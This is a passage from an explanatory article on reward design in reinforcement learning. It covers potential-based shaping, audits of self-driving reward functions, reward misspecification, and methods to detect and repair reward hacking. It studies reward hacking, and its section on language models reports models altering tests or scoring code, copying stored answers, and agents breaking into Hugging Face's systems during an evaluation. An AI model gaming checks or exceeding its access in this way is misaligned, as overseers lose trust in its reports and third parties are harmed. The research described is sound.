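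If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. (In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero when $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The agent can't influence its starting state, so the hints change the return of every policy by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

This example adapts a loop from Klassen's slides. The delivery robot starts at A and can drive round a loop of four places, A, B, C and D. From D it can continue to A or deliver its parcel at the desk, which ends the trip. The robot loses 1 point for each move around the loop and gains 100 for the delivery, with no discounting. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move that brings the robot closer to the desk. Another uses potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C, 9 for D and 0 for the desk.

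| Move | True reward | With a bonus of 3 | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C to D | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| D to A | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| D to the desk | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| **One lap of the loop** | **−4** | **5** | **−4** |
| **Straight from A to the desk** | **97** | **106** | **97** |

With the bonus, every lap adds 5 points, so the robot scores highest by circling forever. The potentials give the same extra reward on the first three moves but subtract all of it when the robot returns to A, so each lap still loses 4 points. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general condition that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

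The factor $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to forget. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the hints on one lap still cancel exactly if the designer includes it. If the designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, they come to

$$3 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 3 - 0.729 \times 9 \approx 1.57$$

so the hints no longer cancel. The four moves of a lap cost 3.44 points after discounting, so circling still doesn't pay in this example. But if the potentials were three times as large, the hints would come to 4.71 and each lap would earn more than it costs.

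Another way to prove the result is to look at the value of each action. With the hints, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ under the best policy becomes

$$Q'_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that this is also true of the values under any policy. A policy that is nearly optimal with the hints is therefore nearly optimal without them.

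Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment or its true reward, no other kind of hint is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other changes may also be safe in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

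The theorem holds for any potential, but a good one is close to the true value of each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state ten squares away has a potential of −12.5. The designer has to know where the goal is, but not the best route to it.

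### Learning speed

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding these hints has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of value. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about value, which the agent still has to correct wherever it is wrong.

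Even a perfect guess can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The shaped reward is then exactly 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action, so the agent should only have to find an action that earns 0 and repeat it. Whether it does so depends on the values its program assigns to actions it hasn't tried:

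- **Starting at 1.** Every action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent keeps switching to untried actions, including bad ones.
- **Starting at −1.** Almost any action looks better once the agent has tried it, so the agent repeats the first one it happened to try.
- **Starting at 0.** The agent learns quickly, but its performance takes a long time to settle, because an untried action looks as good as the best one.

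With starting values of 1 or −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. Müller and Kudenko argue that the ideal starting value is just below 0, where the best action looks better than an untried one and all the others look worse. Starting values 0.01 away from 0 solved the problem.

Setting the starting values is difficult when a neural network estimates them, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. If the designer adds $b/(\gamma - 1)$ to the potential of every state except the end states, each reward before the last step changes by $b$:

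$$\gamma \cdot \frac{b}{\gamma - 1} - \frac{b}{\gamma - 1} = b$$

A suitable $b$ makes up for badly chosen starting values. But the potential at the end must stay at zero, so the agent gets the whole shift back as one large reward or penalty on its last step. At first, this can make every way of ending the episode look good, including failure, or bad, including success. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the way the episode ends matters a lot.

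Discounting can also make a hint negative when the agent does the right thing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that moves from a state with potential 50 to one with potential 50.4 has made progress, but its hint is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104. The best policy stays the same, but early in training this hint steers the agent away from a good move.

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) argue that hints help when they concentrate the agent's exploration on a critical region of the environment. For the delivery robot, that region might be the corridors between the loading bay and the desk.

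### How the episode ends

The potential has to be zero in every end state, including failures. Suppose the robot in the loop example can also crash at D, which ends the trip and costs 5 points. Three moves and a crash have a true total of −8, so it would do better to stay parked at A for 0 points. A designer who calculates the potential from the distance to the desk may give the state "crashed at D" the same potential as D, which is 9. The hints on that trip then add up to 9 − 0 = 9, and its total rises to

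$$-3 - 5 + 9 = 1$$

The robot now earns more reward by crashing beside the desk than by staying parked. Setting the crashed state's potential to 0 makes the hints add up to 0, so the total is −8 again. Müller and Kudenko note that the same rule applies when a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, as most do.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the original reward is right. If a designer sets the cost of a bump at 20 minutes when the owner would say 200, potential-based hints preserve the error. Knox recommends writing a reward function without hints first, then adding the hints as a separate function and plotting both totals during training. If the total with hints rises while the total without them falls, the hints are pushing the agent toward worse behavior. A designer who has combined the two functions in one formula can't make this comparison.

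### Checking driving rewards

To assess published reward functions for self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began, and the other six came from respected venues for driving research. They arbitrarily chose ten papers for closer study and, in most cases, got missing details from the researchers by email.

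They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a problem with the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | The reward includes hints about how to drive, without a good argument that they are safe | 13 of 19 papers included hints, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of trips | A trip that everyone considers worse gets a higher return | 7 of 9 |
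| Tolerance for risk | Driving gets a higher return than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained agent behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters isn't in the reward | No count |
| Overlapping terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | 8 of the 8 whose designers described their process |
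| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

Eight of the ten papers studied closely included hints, such as staying in the middle of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes. None separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe, and only two acknowledged using them. These hints are usually good advice, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. A mild loophole appeared in a racing game, where the car stuck to the centre of the track because the reward favoured it, even when another line would have been better.

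Knox and colleagues' rule is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The distinction isn't always clear. For example, progress towards the destination looks like an outcome, but a reward for each metre of progress gives the same average reward to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, as Knox and colleagues say they would for their own commutes.

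### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. In one of the ten papers collisions appeared to be impossible, so nine rewards remained. Six of them give these returns:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
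|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (Chen and colleagues' reward) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, points for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town streets, points for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Streets crowded with pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards give the parked car a higher return than the crash. (For the crowded streets, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. Their later results follow from −2,342.) In the other four, the points for driving half the route far outweigh the penalty for the crash. In the second row, each metre of progress earns 1 point and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The designers may have chosen that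 weight for damage measured in a much larger unit, but even a penalty of 100 would leave the crash with a much higher return than the parked car.

These returns involve some guesswork about speeds and distances. When a paper didn't give the route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed 1 kilometre. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would usually make the problem worse, because a crash comes at the end of the drive and so is discounted more than the progress before it. One reward had a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, so a crash two seconds ahead counted for only 12% of its penalty.

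Even where crashing has a higher return than parking, a car that can drive well has no incentive to crash on purpose, because arriving safely has the highest return in every row. The comparison between crashing and parking matters when the car can't drive well, for instance in thick fog, and has to choose between a dangerous trip and no trip.

### How often may the car crash?

The third check asks how high the risk of a crash has to be before staying parked scores as well as driving. It uses the standard gamble, with the parked car as the certain option. For the intersection, Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward has three terms: −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are

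$$\begin{aligned}
\text{parked:} &\quad 100 \times (-0.01) = -1 \\
\text{safe crossing:} &\quad 20 \times (-0.01) + 1 = 0.8 \\
\text{crash halfway:} &\quad 10 \times (-0.01) - 10 = -10.1
\end{aligned}$$

If $p$ is the probability of a safe crossing, driving and parking score the same when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

The car can therefore crash on almost one crossing in six before staying parked would earn more reward. At that rate, it completes about 5.06 crossings safely for each crash, plus half of the crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car drives (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 ≈ 111 metres per collision.

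The reward for crowded streets was the strictest of the nine. Its penalty for a collision is $1000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$, so the penalty for hitting someone is 67 times as large at 10 m/s as at 1 m/s. But a car that crashes once every 1.02 kilometres still scores the same as a parked one. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. The seven rewards that failed the second check have no such break-even point, because even a car that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than a parked one. One of the seven was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards.

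The comparison with human drivers is somewhat unfair because the human figures cover all kinds of roads and count only crashes reported to the police, while the simulated car only crosses an intersection, where crashes are more likely. But even if an ordinary drive had one such intersection per kilometre and no other dangers, the break-even rate would be one crash per 5.6 kilometres. For the original calculation to give 2,000 kilometres, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

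Such a large penalty causes practical problems. Some learning programs clip each reward to a fixed range. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving. A more basic problem is that an untrained car crashes constantly. With a severe penalty, it may correctly learn that staying parked scores better than driving at its current skill level, and so never improve.

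Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the car improves. They argue that a lenient penalty can't be right for the whole of training, because as the car gets better, a different penalty is needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving. This seems right for a car that will eventually drive on real roads. In a simulation meant only to compare learning algorithms, a lenient penalty does less harm, as long as nobody reuses the reward elsewhere.

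They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger after all other costs, a reward in dollars would favour making it only if the chance of a death was below

$$\frac{10}{11{,}600{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}160{,}000}$$

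People can dispute the $11.6 million, but it comes from a public process and has a meaning outside the program, unlike the 10 points in Chen and colleagues' reward. Engineers would still need to put dollar values on comfort, delay and fear.

### Driving rewards since the review

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 survey of driving research, sorts reward terms into safety, comfort, progress and obedience to traffic rules. It finds that many are still poorly formulated and that no common standard exists. Shi and Knox's method, which uses a causal graph and questions about pairs of trips, is meant to replace the tuning cycle with something more systematic, but nobody has yet reported using it to train a car.

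Some researchers use self-play, in which many copies of an agent learn by driving among one another in a simulator. A car that constantly has to avoid others may need fewer hints about lanes and distances. But researchers still have to define precisely what the car should do, such as stay on the road, and decide how bad a collision is compared with a late arrival.

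## What happens when the reward is slightly wrong, and can the error be found first?

A small error in a reward can be harmless. When the designer of the delivery robot set the cost of a bump at 190 minutes and the true cost was 210, the robot lost only 0.15 minutes per trip. In general, the loss is small if the error is small for every policy the agent could choose. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected return and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected return under the written reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the best policy for the written reward and $\pi^{*}$ the best for the true one, then

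$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi^{*}) - \epsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi^{*}) - 2\epsilon$$

so the agent loses at most $2\epsilon$. But small errors at each step add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 on every step can change the return by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Designers also tend to check a reward against the behaviour they have in mind, and the error may be far larger for behaviour they never imagined.

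### Why optimisation makes errors worse

Suppose a scanner at the desk reads each parcel's label and the robot earns points for every reading, including repeated readings of the same parcel. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about language models, has a formula that fits this case:

$$r = \alpha\, q + (1 - \alpha)\, s$$

Here $q$ is what the designer cares about, $s$ is something irrelevant that the reward also counts, and $\alpha$, the weight on $q$, measures how well the reward matches the designer's aim. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9, let $q$ be 1 for a delivered parcel, and let $s$ be the number of repeat readings. An ordinary delivery scores 0.9. A robot that circles past the scanner, collects ten repeat readings and never delivers the parcel scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so this is the better policy under the reward even though nine tenths of the weight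 is on delivery.

A weak agent may never discover this. If one in a thousand of the plans it could try involves circling the scanner, an agent that tries ten plans has a 1% chance of finding one. With a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. The agent keeps whichever plan scores best, which is often the one with the most inflated score, so the reward seems to work until the agent can search through enough plans.

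When a reward is slightly wrong, an agent can score highly on it while failing the task it was meant to describe. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward. They weren't potential-based, so they changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

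### Larger networks, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit such errors more. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, social-distancing rules in a pandemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each they chose a true reward, which serves as the task metric, and wrote one or more proxies that were wrong in one of three ways:

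- **Misweighting.** The proxy has the right features but the wrong weights.
- **Ontological.** The proxy uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in only some places or at some times.

They trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of different sizes, where the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Then they checked what happened to the true reward as the networks grew:

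| Environment | Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too low | Misweighting | No |
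| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The abrupt falls came from changes in strategy. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a motorway. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Those controlled by larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged, which raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are all driving at 20 metres per second. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 22, the average rises to 20.9, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

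Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in three other ways, each in one environment. In Riverraid they trained the agent for longer, and the true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task they let the agent control its acceleration more finely, which left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task they tested more people, which gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

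The researchers wrote these proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. Greater skill also helped in Riverraid, where agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as their networks grew, and so scored more in the actual game. A few, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

The insulin result depends on whose preferences count as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. It prevented fewer than that, so Pan and colleagues counted the result as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward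 Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) made health the true reward and cost the faulty proxy, reversing the roles.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can't lead to reward hacking at all. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

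$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are unhackable if improving an agent's score on one can never lower its score on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the written reward omits the kitchen, giving the rooms values of [1, 1, 0]. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. It may score two plans equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values twice as highly.

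The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, while the owner would score them 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

This is an instance of Skalse and colleagues' main theorem. It covers environments with finitely many states and at least two but finitely many actions, where every state is reachable and rewards are Markov. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.)

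The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state-action pair. We can picture the visit counts as a position on a map and each reward function as a slope across it. Unless two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls. In an open set of policies, a policy can move a little in any direction, so some small change raises its value under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

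Looking only at good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best also contains an open set. For a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues found that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite lists by adding a condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies differ only in how often they pick the short corridor at the start of a trip. Any reward function scores them higher for using the corridor more, higher for using it less, or all the same. Two reward functions that don't score them all the same must rank them in the same order or in reverse.

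The main theorem is a special case of a more general theorem in the same paper, which also covers a correct reward used with an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated corridor is less crowded than the real one, the robot can learn a policy that does well in the simulator and badly in the building. Such reversals are also nearly unavoidable on large sets of policies.

Even so, a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since one reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition also counts policies that are good for the owner but score badly on the proxy, though an agent trained on it would probably never try them.

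In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a more practical definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

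This definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for behaving very differently from the base policy. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that a policy spends on a state-action pair, with later visits discounted, the penalty is proportional to the square root of

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\pi}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

An agent that raises a common activity from 50% of its time to 60% adds 0.02 to this sum. One that raises a rare activity from 1% to 50% adds about 24, so circling a scanner incurs a very large penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the proxy score guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. In tests on traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model tasks, agents with penalties of this kind did better on the true reward. The method requires a reasonable base policy and discourages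 useful behaviour that the base policy never shows.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply similar reasoning to very capable agents. They give conditions under which a fixed reward based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their agent knows its environment, and nobody revises its reward as it learns. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking were benign and that designers could usually fix the reward.

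### Language models and hand-written tests

Developers of language models also use hand-written rewards, particularly for programming. The model writes code, a program runs tests on it, and the model earns a reward if the tests pass. The tests are a proxy for working code. They check a limited number of inputs, so code can pass them without solving the problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes did this in programming and research tasks. Some altered the tests or the scoring code, and others copied a stored answer instead of working one out. This is the same problem as the boat's, but a language model can read the code that scores it, so it doesn't have to find the loophole by chance.

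In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to exploit tests in programming tasks also became misaligned in situations unrelated to programming. They had first trained the model further on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's real training process.

A later experiment, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used reinforcement learning alone. Its model also learned to exploit rewards and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents may explain the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways. It seems safe to conclude that faulty tests teach a model to exploit tests, but it is less clear when they also lead to broader misalignment.

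Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate of the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, and that it didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those runs out.

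In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find information about the evaluation.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for comparing models. OpenAI selected 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests with this flaw. We can't infer from this how common such tests are in training, because the audit covered a benchmark and focused on problems that were likely to be faulty. But if a developer trained a model on such a test, correct code that the test rejects would receive no reward, and the model would learn to produce whatever the test accepts.

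### Checking a reward before training

A designer can look for errors before training by comparing the reward with a person's judgement of a few sample trips. Knox and colleagues did this for a single pair when they compared a crash with a parked car. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which extends the check to many pairs. It is the agreement score that helped practitioners choose between reward functions in the studies described earlier.

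The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation. An expert says which trajectory in each pair is better, and a program makes the same comparison using the returns. Then

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only for the expert. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

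Take four trips by the delivery robot, which the owner ranks from best to worst:

1. **Trip A** takes 4 minutes, with no bump.
2. **Trip B** takes 7 minutes, with no bump.
3. **Trip C** takes 30 minutes, with no bump.
4. **Trip D** takes 4 minutes, with a bump.

These make six pairs. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point per minute and 20 for a bump, with no discounting. The returns are −4, −7, −30 and −24, so the reward wrongly puts D above C and gets the other five pairs right. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Other bump penalties give these results:

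| Penalty for a bump | Return of trip D | Agree | Disagree | Tied | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 20 | −24 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 200 | −204 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The designer gets these scores without training any agents. In the Lunar Lander study, practitioners who saw the coefficient had an advantage that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), but they also reported a 30% lower mental workload.

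Muslimani and colleagues then had a program choose the weights. The coefficient jumps when pairs switch order, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to improve gradually, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. Using 148 of the expert's comparisons, the program found weights that led to successful landings in 70% of attempts on average. That is about as good as the 63% that people achieved with the coefficient, but agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed successfully every time.

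Another approach is to measure the distance between two reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed one such measure, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It first converts both functions to a standard form, which removes any potential-based hints. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between their rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

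$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in scale and potential-based hints, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. EPIC compares the sizes of rewards as well as their order, but Muslimani and colleagues point out that measures like this need the true reward for comparison. They are therefore much less useful to a designer who is still trying to write that reward than to researchers testing a method on a problem where it is known.

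A high correlation between proxy and true returns is also weak evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 trajectories from each of several agents. It was positive in all but one of the tasks they checked, including some where the agents hacked the reward.

### Checking the trained agent

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect reward hacking after training, without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of one trusted policy that had acceptable results, and flagged the policy if its actions differed too much. Each detector was scored by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. A policy that acts differently from the trusted one may be harmful or may be better,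 and the size of the difference doesn't show which.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask a person instead, and use the answers to repair the reward:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward and supplies a reference policy, such as an imitation of current practice.
2. An agent trains on the proxy.
3. A person compares trajectories from the trained agent with trajectories from the reference policy.
4. A neural network learns a correction $g$, and the new reward is $\hat{r} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$.
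5. The agent trains on the new reward, and the process repeats.

If the delivery robot circles the scanner, the person prefers the reference policy's ordinary deliveries. The program could correct the reward by raising it for ordinary deliveries or lowering it for circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the training to favour lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high. The training also discourages changes to the reward for trajectories that the original reward already ranks correctly.

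The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks based on those of Pan and colleagues, and on a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid task, the faulty reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and the agent can make them all look watered by standing at a sprinkler. Within the number of comparisons the researchers allowed, the repaired rewards performed at least as well as every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch. The repaired rewards also did better than penalties for departing from the reference policy, which work poorly when that policy is poor.

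Each result is an average of only three training runs. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. A person would have to compare whole trajectories, and a single trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person makes no mistakes and compares every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. Under these assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for the set containing just the agent's policy and the reference policy.

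### What a sample of trajectories can miss

In the example with four trips, any bump penalty above 26 puts trip D below trip C and so gives a perfect coefficient of 1. A designer who wrote 27 would get that score even though the owner's figure is 200. Suppose a corridor saves three minutes but carries a 5% risk of a bump. At 27, the expected penalty is 1.35 minutes, so the robot takes the corridor. At the owner's figure, the expected penalty is 10 minutes, so each trip through the corridor is a net loss equivalent to 7 minutes. The sample contains no pair of trips that tests this trade-off. Adding a safe trip of 100 minutes would help, provided the owner still prefers it to a bump.

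The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight, although an agent's behavior depends mostly on which trajectories rank highest. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so if the reward reverses only the best two, the coefficient is still (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. This error is harmless if the two trajectories are almost equally good, but serious if the robot hit someone in the second-best one.

Rare behaviour may not appear in the sample. If 1% of trips contain a fault, a random sample of 12 has an 89% chance of including none. Loopholes are even harder to sample before training, because an untrained robot almost never circles a scanner ten times, whereas a robot trained on the faulty reward may do it on every trip. Designers can add trips that they suspect the reward would score wrongly, but only the ones they think of. Inverse reward design handles this problem by making the agent cautious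 in situations that the designer hadn't considered.

Sampling from the trained agent, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, is more likely to reveal loopholes because the agent has already searched for them. But it reveals only the loopholes that agent found. In the insulin task, when the researchers trained an agent on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, its true performance eventually got worse. So a reward that passes the check with one agent needs to be checked again when someone trains a more capable agent on it, or trains the same agent for longer.

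## Does learning the reward, or having a language model write it, remove the work?

A program can infer a reward's numbers from a person's demonstrations of the task or from their choices between trajectories, and a language model can write the whole reward function from a description. These methods save a lot of typing, but a person still has to provide the demonstrations, choices or description.

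### Learning from demonstrations

Suppose the owner steers the delivery robot for a week. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the owner's choices are optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, quotes their view that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A robot that had learned the owner's reward could plan new routes in another building, where copying the owner's movements would not work.

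Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a person's behaviour when the reward depends only on the state. If $a_1$ is the action the owner takes in each state, the owner's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

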